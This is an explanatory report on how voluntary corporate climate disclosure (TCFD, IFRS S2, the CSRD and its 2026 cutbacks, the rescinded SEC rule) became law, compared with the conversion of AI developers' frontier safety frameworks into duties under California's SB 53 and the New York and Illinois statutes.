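# From voluntary climate disclosure to mandatory reporting as a path for AI safety frameworks

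## What does it mean to turn voluntary disclosure into a legal duty?

Disclosure means that a company publishes information about itself that outsiders could not easily get otherwise, such as its debts, accident record, or greenhouse gas emissions. Some companies disclose voluntarily, because investors ask or competitors already do it, while others do so because a statute or regulator requires it. Governments often make disclosure mandatory after companies have practiced it voluntarily for some years, and they tend to copy the form of the voluntary practice.

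Corporate climate reporting has gone from voluntary to compulsory in much of the world. In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Its recommendations of June 2017 gave companies a common, voluntary template for describing the risks that climate change poses to their business. *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy* (Dewey, 2026) lists fifteen jurisdictions that have since made climate reporting compulsory, counting the European Union as one.

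The companies that build the most capable AI models started later. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would assess severe risks from its models and what it would do at specified risk levels. Other developers wrote similar documents, now generally called frontier safety frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 a wider group promised governments to publish them. California made such a framework a legal duty in 2025 through SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has tied the frameworks to its AI Act through a voluntary Code of Practice. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do.

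Legislators gave nearly the same reason for requiring disclosure in both climate and AI safety. The European Union issued non-binding reporting guidelines in 2017 and 2019. In the preamble to its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of December 2022, it concluded that the earlier, general set had done little to improve the quality of reports. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, so readers could not be sure of being able to compare companies. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California lawmakers credited the major AI developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

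We first need some terms, mostly from accounting, to judge whether AI safety frameworks will follow the same path as climate disclosure, which went from voluntary template to legal duty, and whatever came after.

### The terms

A reporting standard is a detailed set of rules on what a report must contain and how to measure it, so that readers can compare companies' reports. One example is IFRS S1, which the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued in 2023 for sustainability risks in general, together with IFRS S2 for climate. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* traces the standard to calls from readers of financial reports for more consistency. The ISSB cannot make anyone use its standards unless a government or regulator adopts them.

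Comply or explain is a softer arrangement, under which a company either makes a disclosure or states why it has not. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) chose it for climate. The FCA's *Proposals to enhance climate-related disclosures by listed issuers* (2020) required commercial companies with a premium listing in London to state each year whether their disclosures were consistent with the TCFD's recommendations, and to explain any gap. A retailer that had not yet measured its emissions could satisfy the rule by saying so and giving its reasons. In *Disclosure of climate-related information by listed companies*, the law firm Slaughter and May told clients that the disclosures would "not be mandatory", though the regulator already planned to consult on removing the option to explain. Before 2022, the EU had a similar rule, under which a company with no policy on, say, employee matters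 had to give a reasoned explanation. The EU dropped it after deciding that this special treatment of policies had confused companies without improving their reports.

Assurance is a check of a report by an independent professional, usually an accountant. For limited assurance, the checker makes inquiries and states that they found nothing to suggest a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the checker tests much more of the evidence and gives a positive opinion that the report is right, as an auditor does for annual accounts. If a company reports 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from its boilers, a limited check might compare that figure with last year's and ask about any jump. A reasonable check would also trace a sample of the figure back to the fuel invoices. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) kept limited assurance for sustainability reports and removed the plan for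 reasonable assurance standards, expressly to avoid raising companies' costs.

Materiality is the test of what a report must include. Under financial materiality, a company reports matters that affect its value and so concern its investors, such as having a factory on a flood plain. IAS Plus' *IFRS S1* defines information as material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders, the main readers of financial reports. *General requirements for disclosure of sustainability-related financial information*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, attributes this focus to the ISSB standards as a whole. The EU's test, double materiality, also covers the company's effects on people and the environment, and a matter that meets either part of the test must be reported. If the factory pollutes a river and no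 one is ever likely to sue or fine its owner, investors may have no reason to care, but the owner must still report the pollution. AI safety laws are closer to this second part of the EU's test. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk by harm to the public (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident) and did not mention the developer's share price.

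The GHG Protocol, the body whose accounting rules most companies use, divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those elsewhere in its value chain. For an AI developer, gas turbines beside its own data center fall in Scope 1, grid electricity in Scope 2, and the manufacture of the chips it buys in Scope 3. The GHG Protocol's original corporate standard required companies that followed it to report Scopes 1 and 2 but made Scope 3 optional, even though Scope 3 can be the largest. Lawmakers and judges continue to dispute Scope 3 reporting in large part because the figures depend on other companies' records.

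A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do at set risk levels. A typical commitment would be to withhold a model that can give expert help in making a biological weapon until working safeguards are in place. SB 53 uses the name "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". While a climate report consists mostly of facts and judgments about a company's situation, with some targets, a safety framework consists mostly of protocols, which are promises about the developer's own future conduct. The law can enforce these promises in addition to the disclosure itself.

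### Four ways to harden a voluntary document

A law can require a company to publish a document, specify what the document must contain, require an outside check, and require the company to do what it wrote. Legislators can use any of these requirements without the others, and the results differ a great deal.

Larkmoor is a hypothetical AI developer with a model and revenues large enough to bring it under the state laws. It has voluntarily published a safety framework that promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated threshold until safeguards are ready. Then a competitor announces a launch date, and Larkmoor releases its next model without running the test.

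If no law covers the subject, the main consequence for Larkmoor is embarrassment. General laws against misleading statements could apply if someone showed that the framework deceived customers or investors. But Larkmoor had no duty to any particular person to run the test, and it can remove the framework from its website at any time.

A duty to publish removes that last option, because Larkmoor would now commit an offense if it didn't keep a framework online. It could still skip the test without breaching this duty. It could also replace the framework with two pages of generalities, since a duty only to publish sets no standard for quality.

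A duty about content makes the two pages unlawful. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. Larkmoor must now explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous. It still chooses the threshold, because the statute requires each developer to describe its approach but does not prescribe one. It may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. Climate standards can be much more specific. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which spell out the CSRD's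 requirements, specify individual data points, so readers can compare companies line by line.

So far, nobody outside Larkmoor knows about the missing test unless an employee talks or the company's own release documents reveal it. An outside audit makes discovery more likely, and Illinois is the first state to require one. From 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with the act and its internal controls. An auditor at Larkmoor would ask for the test results behind the release and find none. The audit report must explain each deviation from the act, and within 30 days Larkmoor would have to publish a redacted copy and send the report to two state offices. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move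 from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passage. The enacted law only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so Larkmoor broke the law when it released the model untested. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If Larkmoor also announced that it had followed its framework, that would be a separate violation, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance unless the developer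 made them reasonably and in good faith.

Larkmoor could have avoided this duty by amending its own framework. Before the release, it could have made the test optional in urgent cases, then published the new text with a justification within the 30 days that SB 53 allows. A company that expects penalties for breaking specific promises also has a reason to make vaguer ones. The duty to comply is therefore only as strong as the rules on what a framework must contain, and California's rules give developers a lot of discretion.

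Climate reporting laws have mostly required companies to publish specified information and have it checked by outsiders. The CSRD, as the European Union adopted it, requires companies to disclose "any plans they may have" to make their business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. This is a duty to disclose a plan, whereas the EU put duties to act on environmental harm in a separate directive on supply chains. Dewey distinguishes that directive from the reporting rules for this reason. California's AI law puts both kinds of duty in one statute and lets the company draft the terms.

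### The two sequences side by side

| Climate reporting | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| December 2015: TCFD established | |
| June 2017: TCFD recommendations | |
| June 2019: EU climate reporting guidelines | |
| January 2021: UK comply-or-explain rule | |
| December 2022: CSRD | |
| 2023: IFRS S1 and S2; California's SB 253 and SB 261 | September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
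| March 2024: US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) climate rule | May 2024: Seoul commitments; August 2024: EU AI Act in force; September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047 |
| April 2025: EU delay directive; November 2025: SB 261 injunction | June 2025: New York legislature passes RAISE Act; July 2025: EU Code of Practice; September 2025: SB 53 signed |
| February 2026: Directive (EU) 2026/470; November 2026: Ninth Circuit ruling and first SB 253 deadline | January 2026: SB 53 in force; July 2026: Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |

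AI safety frameworks became a legal duty faster than climate disclosure did. The UK's comply-or-explain rule came three and a half years after the TCFD's recommendations, and it still let companies decline to disclose. California enacted its statute, on the second attempt, two years after Anthropic published its first framework, and had no comply-or-explain stage. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the first attempt, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, as a stricter version of the same law.

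Climate disclosure duties have also been cut back. The EU postponed part of its reporting timetable in 2025, and in 2026 it limited the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The SEC's rule for public companies in the United States never took effect. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 a federal appeals court stopped California from requiring reports on climate-related financial risk and "indirect" emissions, but allowed it to require figures for companies' own emissions and for the energy they buy. The ruling is preliminary, and Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) warns that the remaining requirements could also be blocked if the trial court finds that they cannot be separated from the others.

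The state AI laws have had much less time to attract the same treatment. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Disclosure filings under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* begin in January 2027, and the main Illinois duties take effect a year later. As happened with climate disclosure, voluntary AI frameworks have already become legal duties. It is not yet clear whether these duties will change what developers do, or whether legislatures and courts will keep them in place.

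## How did the TCFD recommendations become law in many countries?

Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2015, created the TCFD. According to the accounting firm PwC, the concern was that poor disclosure kept investors and lenders from pricing climate risk properly, which could threaten financial stability. Companies sometimes considered physical risks, such as a flood at a factory, but they more often ignored transition risks, which come from the move to a low-carbon economy. For instance, a new carbon tax could make a profitable plant unprofitable.

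The FSB gave the work to a task force of 32 private-sector members, with Michael Bloomberg as chair, which included both companies that write climate reports and investors that read them. The task force focused narrowly on how climate change affects a company, while most climate disclosure schemes at the time dealt with how a company affects the environment. This focus probably made it easier for financial regulators to adopt the TCFD's text later, because they exist to protect investors and markets and did not have to claim a wider mandate.

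### Eleven disclosures

The final text, the TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017), has eleven recommended disclosures under four headings, or pillars:

- Governance: how the board oversees climate risks and opportunities, and what part management plays in assessing and managing them.
- Strategy: which risks and opportunities the company has identified over the short, medium and long term; how they affect its business and financial planning; and how resilient its strategy is under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2 °C or less.
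- Risk management: how the company identifies and assesses climate risks, how it manages them, and how this work fits into its general risk management.
- Metrics and targets: the metrics it uses; its Scope 1, Scope 2 and, "if appropriate", Scope 3 emissions; and its targets, with its performance against them.

The strategy and metrics pillars apply only where the information is material to investors. The governance and risk management pillars apply regardless, so a company that considers climate change irrelevant to its finances would still describe who on the board looks into the question.

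According to the TCFD's last status report, *2023 Status Report*, just over 4,850 organizations supported the recommendations, up from about 100 in 2017. The number of supporters is a poor measure of reporting, because they only had to express support, and they included governments and civil society groups as well as companies. The task force also used AI software to check what 1,365 large public companies had disclosed in more than 19,000 reports. For fiscal year 2022, 58% of these companies made at least five of the eleven recommended disclosures, up from 18% two years earlier, but only 4% made all eleven.

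Even these figures are generous, since the software checked only whether a report contained matching information, not its quality. Companies were also four times as likely to put the information in a sustainability or annual report as in a financial filing, where the TCFD wanted it. In 2022, 71% of companies reported the metrics they used and 66% reported emissions, but only 11% described how their strategy would hold up under different scenarios. In an earlier TCFD survey of more than 200 companies, nearly 90% had called that disclosure somewhat or very difficult.

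Some of the growth in disclosure was mandatory. By fiscal year 2022, several countries, including the UK, Brazil and the Philippines, had rules in force that drew on the TCFD recommendations. European companies averaged 7.2 disclosures and North American companies 4.6, and regulation may explain part of that gap.

### From investors' request to legal duty

The TCFD credits the spread of its recommendations to the companies that adopted them voluntarily, the investors who pressed companies to do so, and the FSB's promotion of them to governments. The TCFD was judging its own work, which Bloomberg's covering letter calls "an unequivocal success", but the order of events fits its account. When the recommendations came out in 2017, more than 100 chief executives and financial institutions responsible for about $25 trillion in assets endorsed them. A group of 390 investors wrote to the leaders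 of the G20 countries asking them to endorse the recommendations too. Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition, then pressed the world's largest corporate emitters to follow the recommendations in their reporting.

Organizations that already ran voluntary reporting schemes also rewrote them to match the TCFD recommendations. By 2019 these included CDP, which collects environmental data from companies through questionnaires, and the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors. A company that kept answering CDP's questionnaire would therefore have moved toward the TCFD's template without deciding to adopt it.

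In a 2022 TCFD survey, asset managers and asset owners said the biggest obstacle to their own climate reporting was that they still got insufficient information from the companies they invested in. They could press a company to disclose, but couldn't force it to.

The UK moved from voluntary to mandatory climate disclosure in stages. The FCA's comply-or-explain rule applied to companies with a premium listing from January 2021. Through a glossary entry called *TCFD Final Report*, the FCA's rulebook refers to the document the task force published in June 2017 instead of setting out its own list of climate disclosures.

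For fiscal year 2022, the FCA extended its rule to companies with a standard listing and introduced requirements for asset managers with more than £50 billion under management. In the same year, the government and Parliament amended the Companies Act to require climate disclosures from certain companies and partnerships with more than 500 employees, including some unlisted ones. The amended Act makes most of the TCFD's content compulsory, though in different wording. It partly keeps the comply-or-explain approach, since directors may omit some disclosures, including the one on scenarios, if they reasonably believe that readers do not need them to understand the business and they explain why.

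Other regulators also started with comply or explain before making reporting mandatory. The Philippines applied it to all listed companies for their 2019 annual reports and made reporting mandatory three years later. Singapore's stock exchange introduced comply or explain in 2022. It made reporting mandatory in 2023 for companies in finance, energy, and agriculture, food and forestry, and in 2024 for those in transport and in materials and buildings.

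New Zealand legislated more directly. In October 2021, its parliament passed a climate disclosure law that required its accounting standard setter, the External Reporting Board, to write standards based on the TCFD's recommendations. The board finished them in December 2022, and they took effect the next month. They covered banks and asset managers with more than NZ$1 billion in assets, insurers with more than NZ$250 million in annual premiums, and listed issuers with more than NZ$60 million in securities. The board also filled in details that the TCFD had left open, such as which scenarios a company must analyze. New Zealand requires at least three: one with 1.5 °C of warming, one with 3 °C or more, and another of the company's choice.

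By October 2023, the TCFD counted 19 jurisdictions that had adopted or proposed requirements based on its recommendations, and together they accounted for close to 60% of the world's economic output. Fourteen had rules in force, two had rules that would apply by 2025, and three had only proposals. The rules ranged from legislation for public companies to guidelines for a few financial institutions, and only seven of the 19 jurisdictions explicitly required outside assurance. The FSB (2023) reported that all of its member jurisdictions had requirements, guidance or expectations on climate disclosure or had taken steps toward them, but that description also covers a country that has only made a proposal.

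The TCFD argues that the voluntary phase was useful in itself, because companies could develop their reporting gradually and learn from investors' reactions. This is plausible but hard to test without a comparable case in which governments legislated from the start. The argument also leaves out the role of regulators. The TCFD's text was voluntary for companies, but a body of financial regulators had commissioned it, and in July 2021 the same body urged financial authorities to build their rules on it. Those authorities had a single, widely known text to copy. AI developers each wrote their own frontier safety framework, and no official body had given them a common template.

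### What IFRS S2 added

The FSB disbanded the task force in October 2023, after its last status report, and asked the ISSB to monitor companies' progress from 2024. By then the ISSB had published IFRS S1 and IFRS S2. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, endorsed both in July 2023 and called on its 130 member jurisdictions to consider how to adopt or apply them.

IFRS S2 includes all eleven of the TCFD's disclosures and adds to them. It requires companies to disclose Scope 3 emissions wherever they are material. Companies in commercial banking, insurance and asset management must also give information on the emissions of the businesses they finance. A company with a net emissions target must disclose how much it plans to rely on carbon credits to meet it, and every company must report industry-specific metrics.

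The ISSB softened these demands with reliefs. In its first year under the standards, a company may leave out Scope 3 emissions, omit comparisons with the previous year, report only on climate, and publish its disclosures after its financial statements. Other reliefs are permanent. For several of the harder estimates, a company need only use information it can obtain "without undue cost or effort". If it lacks the skills or resources to quantify the financial effects it expects, it may describe them in words.

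In December 2025 the ISSB relaxed IFRS S2 further, mostly for financial firms. These firms may leave out emissions associated with derivatives, the shares and bonds they help clients issue, and the risks they insure. The ISSB also clarified that if a regulator requires part of a company to measure emissions by a method other than the GHG Protocol's, the company may use that method for that part. The changes apply from January 2027, though companies can use them earlier.

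The number of countries that have adopted the ISSB standards is easy to overstate because "adoption" can mean several things. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation (2025), the ISSB's parent organization, counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards, otherwise used them, or were finalizing steps to introduce them. It published full profiles of 17. According to RegTech Analyst's *ISSB standards gain traction in global markets*, 14 of these had committed to full adoption, two were taking only the climate requirements, and one was incorporating the standards in part. Sixteen more were still finalizing their approach, though 12 of those had already published standards fully aligned with the ISSB's or equivalent in function.

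*Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026), a more recent count by S&P Global, lists 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards by 22 July 2026 and 11 more that planned to. Some of the 35 make use of the standards voluntary or have changed them to suit local conditions, so fewer than 35 require companies to follow IFRS S2 as the ISSB wrote it. Dewey's list of fifteen jurisdictions with mandatory climate reporting is closer to a count of legal requirements, although it includes the EU, which has its own standards.

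Governments are also still revising their rules, with some loosening them and others tightening them. Brazil, an early adopter, had made reporting under the ISSB standards mandatory for listed companies from January 2026. In June 2026, before the first mandatory reports were due, its securities regulator returned to comply or explain, on the grounds that companies should be free to weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs. In July, South Korea extended the reporting requirement that starts in 2028 to more listed companies, lowering the threshold from 30 trillion won in assets to 10 trillion. It cited the effect of conflict in the Middle East on energy prices. New Zealand's standard setter has proposed replacing its own climate standard with a version of IFRS S2, mainly so that investors can compare New Zealand companies with Australian ones, but the new standard would not be mandatory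 until 2033.

### One disclosure in four texts

The wording of the scenario disclosure, which few companies made voluntarily, changed from one text to the next. Suppose a cement maker has a kiln on a low-lying coast. It faces a physical risk, because the sea may flood the kiln, and a transition risk, because governments may tax the large amounts of carbon dioxide that making cement releases.

In its technical guidance, the TCFD (2017) defined a scenario as "a path of development leading to a particular outcome" and stressed that scenarios are hypothetical, not forecasts. The cement maker might imagine one scenario where governments hold warming below 2 °C with a high carbon price, and another where warming reaches 4 °C and the sea rises further. It would then work out how its current strategy would fare in each.

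The TCFD recommends that a company describe how resilient its strategy is under different scenarios, including one with warming of 2 °C or less. That scenario matters for a cement maker because it is the one with a steep carbon price. The TCFD Knowledge Hub's *Recommended Disclosures* suggests that companies discuss where climate change may affect their strategy, how the strategy might change in response, the possible effects on revenues, costs and assets, and which scenarios and time horizons they considered. But the cement maker can legally ignore all of this.

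Where a government has made IFRS S2 binding, the cement maker must use scenario analysis to assess its resilience. The method only has to be "commensurate with the entity's circumstances", which depend on how exposed the company is and on the skills and resources available to it. A written description of each scenario might be enough for a small company, but a large cement producer would struggle to justify leaving out numbers. IFRS S2 does not prescribe a level of warming for the scenarios. The cement maker must disclose which scenarios it used, why it considers them relevant, and whether any of them is in line with the latest international climate agreement. It could therefore leave out the low-warming scenario, the only one the TCFD had specified, if it could defend that choice and was open about it.

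The European climate standard of 2023, ESRS E1, is stricter about which scenarios a company must consider. To identify physical risks, such as a flooded kiln, the cement maker must consider at least one high-emissions scenario. For transition risks, such as a carbon price, it must consider at least one scenario that limits warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. It must then report the results of its resilience analysis. Companies wrote their first reports under this wording. The European Commission adopted revised standards in July 2026.

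California's SB 261 restores the 2 °C scenario by reference, because it requires companies to report in accordance with the TCFD's June 2017 recommendations or any successor to them. A company that cannot complete every disclosure must do what it can, explain the gaps in detail, and describe how it will fill them. A cement maker that had never run a scenario analysis could comply for the time being by saying so and setting out a plan to run one. It could instead report under IFRS S2, which the state's Air Resources Board accepts and which does not prescribe a particular temperature. The courts have blocked SB 261, so companies do not have to report under it for now.

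### The American rule that never took effect

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also drew on the TCFD when it proposed a climate rule in March 2022. It adopted a narrower version on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), that version would have required public companies to describe any climate risks likely to have a material impact on them, their processes for managing those risks, and any climate target that materially affected the business. They would also have had to describe the board's oversight of climate risks whether or not those risks were material, much as the TCFD had recommended.

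The SEC's rule would have required larger companies to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions where these were material, and later to have an outsider check the figures. Companies would also have had to show in their financial statements what storms, wildfires and other severe weather had cost them, above a threshold of one percent. The SEC had dropped Scope 3 emissions from its proposal. The rule required less on scenario analysis than any of the other texts. A company would have had to describe its analysis only if it already used one and had concluded from it that a climate risk was reasonably likely to be material.

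Within weeks, challengers had filed petitions against the rule in several federal appeals courts, and a judicial panel sent them all to the Eighth Circuit. On 4 April 2024 the SEC suspended the rule until the court decided the case, but the court never did. In March 2025 the SEC, under new leadership, voted to stop defending the rule but did not begin to repeal it. In July 2025 it asked the court to rule on the legality of the regulation it would no longer defend, a step that Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program describes as unusual. Presumably a court defeat would have spared the SEC a formal repeal, which requires public consultation and which opponents can also challenge.

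The judges declined. They put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them*. The challengers asked the court to lift the hold, and the Climate Litigation Database records that the court refused on 21 May 2026. Eight days later the SEC proposed to rescind the rule.

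The SEC's main argument against its 2024 climate disclosure rules is that it lacked the legal authority to impose them. The Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items that a company must disclose when it offers securities to the public, and lets the SEC add others that are "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The commission relied on this and similar powers in 2024, but now holds that they don't authorize dozens of pages of rules on a single topic for nearly every public company. The rules in the UK and New Zealand don't have this problem because the UK government and New Zealand's parliament had passed legislation specifically on climate disclosure. The SEC had only general powers and a majority of one, and a later majority could interpret those powers differently.

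The SEC also argues that the rule is unnecessary because investors ask companies for the information they want and companies often provide it voluntarily, which the agency expects to continue. The EU and the FCA had looked at voluntary reporting and concluded that it left too many gaps. The TCFD's own figures support them to some extent, since the North American companies in its sample made fewer than half of the eleven disclosures on average. The SEC could reply that many of the missing disclosures would not have mattered to investors, and the TCFD's software did not consider materiality when it searched for them. Some large investors disagree with the SEC about what they need. Chemnick (2026) reports in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* that public pension fund managers told the agency that mandatory disclosure gives them valuable information they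 cannot always get otherwise.

The SEC stopped taking comments on 3 August 2026 and does not appear to have held a final vote since. Until it votes, the rule remains suspended and the Eighth Circuit's case stays on hold. A vote to rescind the rule may not settle the matter. Investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal, and Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* suggests that the agency could soon be sued over it.

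## Why did the European Union extend climate reporting and then cut it back?

The European Parliament and the member states legislated on sustainability reporting directly, so the EU did not share the SEC's problem with legal authority. The CSRD of December 2022 brought tens of thousands of companies under detailed reporting rules. Directive (EU) 2026/470 of February 2026, known as Omnibus I, released most of them, many before they had published a report.

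### What the CSRD required

The CSRD amended the Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014, which covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. The new law kept those companies and, as EUbusiness reported, added all other large companies and almost every company listed on a regulated market. A company counted as large if it met two of three thresholds, which Dewey gives as 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in total assets. According to the European Parliament, the law also covered non-EU companies with more than €150 million in turnover in the EU.

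Companies were to start reporting in waves. Those already covered by the 2014 directive went first, reporting in 2025 on financial year 2024. Other large companies were to follow a year later, and small and medium-sized listed companies a year after that, though these smaller companies could opt out for two years. Non-EU companies were to start with financial year 2028.

All the EU companies except the smaller listed ones had to use the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the European Commission adopted in July 2023. EFRAG, an association that advises the Commission on reporting standards, had drafted them. They cover pollution, biodiversity, working conditions and corruption as well as climate. The Commission was also meant to write standards for particular industries, the first by June 2026.

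An auditor had to give limited assurance on each report. The Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance, a stricter check, by October 2028 if it found that auditors and companies could manage it.

### What double materiality adds

Suppose a company ships plastic pellets, and some of them spill into a harbor every year. The lost pellets are worth very little, and the company has no reason to expect a fine, a lawsuit or a boycott. Under the ISSB standards it could leave the spills out of its report, because investors would make the same decisions either way. Under the CSRD it must also assess the harm to marine life and report the spills if that harm is serious.

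If the government then announces heavy fines for spills, the spills start to matter to investors too, and both sets of standards require the company to report them. The two sets therefore differ mainly on harms that nobody makes the company pay for.

Double materiality also takes more work because a company has to consider its effects across a long list of subjects before it knows which ones to report. The preamble to Omnibus I mentions the risk that auditors push companies to spend too much on this assessment or to report information nobody needs.

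Even so, the European Union kept double materiality and reduced how much companies have to report. For example, the revised standards limit the disclosure on microplastics to primary microplastics, which are particles manufactured at that size. The disclosure covers the company's pellets but not the fragments that form when its customers' bottles break up at sea.

### Delay, exemption, simplification

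The Commission proposed the Omnibus I package in February 2025. Its first part became law within two months as Directive (EU) 2025/794, which A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* (2026) calls the "stop-the-clock" measure. It gave the second and third waves of companies two more years, so a large company due to report on financial year 2025 could start with financial year 2027 instead.

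The first wave got no such delay, because those companies had already begun reporting. In July 2025 the Commission gave them a smaller concession and let them keep omitting certain information for two more years, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*. This included the financial effects they expected from some sustainability risks.

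Lawmakers used the extra time to decide who should report. Under Omnibus I, which took effect on 18 March 2026, a company must report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The old rule covered companies that exceeded any two of three much lower thresholds. A retailer with 3,000 employees and €400 million in turnover therefore does not have to report, and neither does a commodity trader with 200 employees and €5 billion in turnover.

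Estimates differ on how many companies must still report. Dewey says that about 80% of previously covered companies are now exempt. MyBusinessFuture's *CSRD Post-2026* (2026) also gives 80%, but attributes to the Commission an estimate that about 5,000 of 50,000 companies remain covered, which would be a 90% cut. The 80% figure may date from the Commission's original proposal, which set a lower turnover threshold than the final law.

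The European Commission adopted the simplified standards last, on 3 July, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), where it reports that EFRAG's draft had reduced the mandatory data points by 61%. The cut exceeds 70% when voluntary data points are included, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026), a notice from PANA, Poland's audit regulator. Companies had to report "mandatory" data points on particular subjects, such as pollution, only if the subject was material.

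The Commission then loosened EFRAG's draft further. It gave companies another year before they must report expected financial effects, and more discretion over which pollutants to cover. The draft had allowed companies to leave out immaterial information, but the Commission said they "shall not" report it, with some exceptions. The standards entered into force on 10 November 2026, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*. They apply to financial years from 2027, though companies may use them a year early.

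| | CSRD before the cuts | After Omnibus I and the revised standards |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Any two of: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million total assets; also smaller listed companies | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €150 million turnover in the EU, with a large subsidiary there or a branch above €40 million | Over €450 million turnover in the EU, with a subsidiary or branch above €200 million |
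| Number of companies | About 50,000 | About 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Mandatory data points | 2023 standards | About 60% fewer |
| Industry standards | First set due June 2026 | Dropped |
| Assurance | Limited, with reasonable assurance planned | Limited only |

The EU wants companies to tag their reports so that software can read and compare them, but Omnibus I suspends that duty until the Commission adopts the tagging rules. Auditors still lack common EU standards for limited assurance, which, according to the law itself, has contributed to companies' problems with their auditors. Omnibus I moved the deadline for those standards from October 2026 to July 2027. Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026) reports that the Commission began consulting on a draft in November.

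### Cost and competitiveness

The official reason for the cuts was competitiveness. The preamble to Omnibus I cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, which called sustainability reporting "a major source of regulatory burden". Lawmakers reasoned that the largest companies have the largest effects on people and the environment and can best afford to report on them. When the member states approved the law, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna presented it as a step toward "a more competitive Union", in remarks reposted by Sustainability Reports.

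The best evidence on cost is EFRAG's analysis, which the Commission summarizes in the July regulation. EFRAG estimated that its simplified draft would save companies an average of 34% of their reporting costs over 2027–2031, or €3.7 billion. Adding the savings for their suppliers and other business partners brings the total to about €4.7 billion.

Those figures imply that the 2023 standards would have cost the companies still in scope about €11 billion over the five years. If there were around 10,000 such companies, as an 80% cut would suggest, each would have spent very roughly €200,000 a year. That is a real expense, but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions in turnover. It would have been a much larger burden for the companies with 250 or 300 employees that Omnibus I exempted. This supports raising the thresholds better than it supports simplifying the standards for the companies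 still in scope.

EFRAG's numbers are forecasts for its own draft, not for the looser version that the Commission adopted. They also cover only the costs of reporting. EFRAG found the benefits hard to quantify and mostly described them in words, though it did consider what investors and the public would lose from the cuts and expected no significant effect on them.

Small suppliers also complained about requests for data from their customers. A large company that must report Scope 3 emissions asks its suppliers for data, so a parts maker with twenty large customers might receive twenty different questionnaires even if the CSRD did not apply to it. The original law had limited what the standards could demand from small suppliers, but the EU concluded that these suppliers were still getting disproportionate requests.

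Omnibus I lets suppliers with up to 1,000 employees refuse to provide information beyond what a short voluntary standard covers. A contract clause that demands more for CSRD reporting does not bind the supplier, and a customer that asks for more must tell the supplier it can refuse. The customer may use estimates for the missing information. This protection covers only requests made for CSRD reports, so a bank can still ask for the same figures for its own risk management.

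### Lost data and early movers

After the cuts, most of the companies that the CSRD would have covered no longer have to report, and the others will report less. Where suppliers refuse to answer, estimates will replace some measured data. Lawmakers partly acknowledged the risk of losing information by requiring the Commission to report by April 2031 on whether to extend the duty to more companies again, after considering what data investors need to finance the EU's climate goals.

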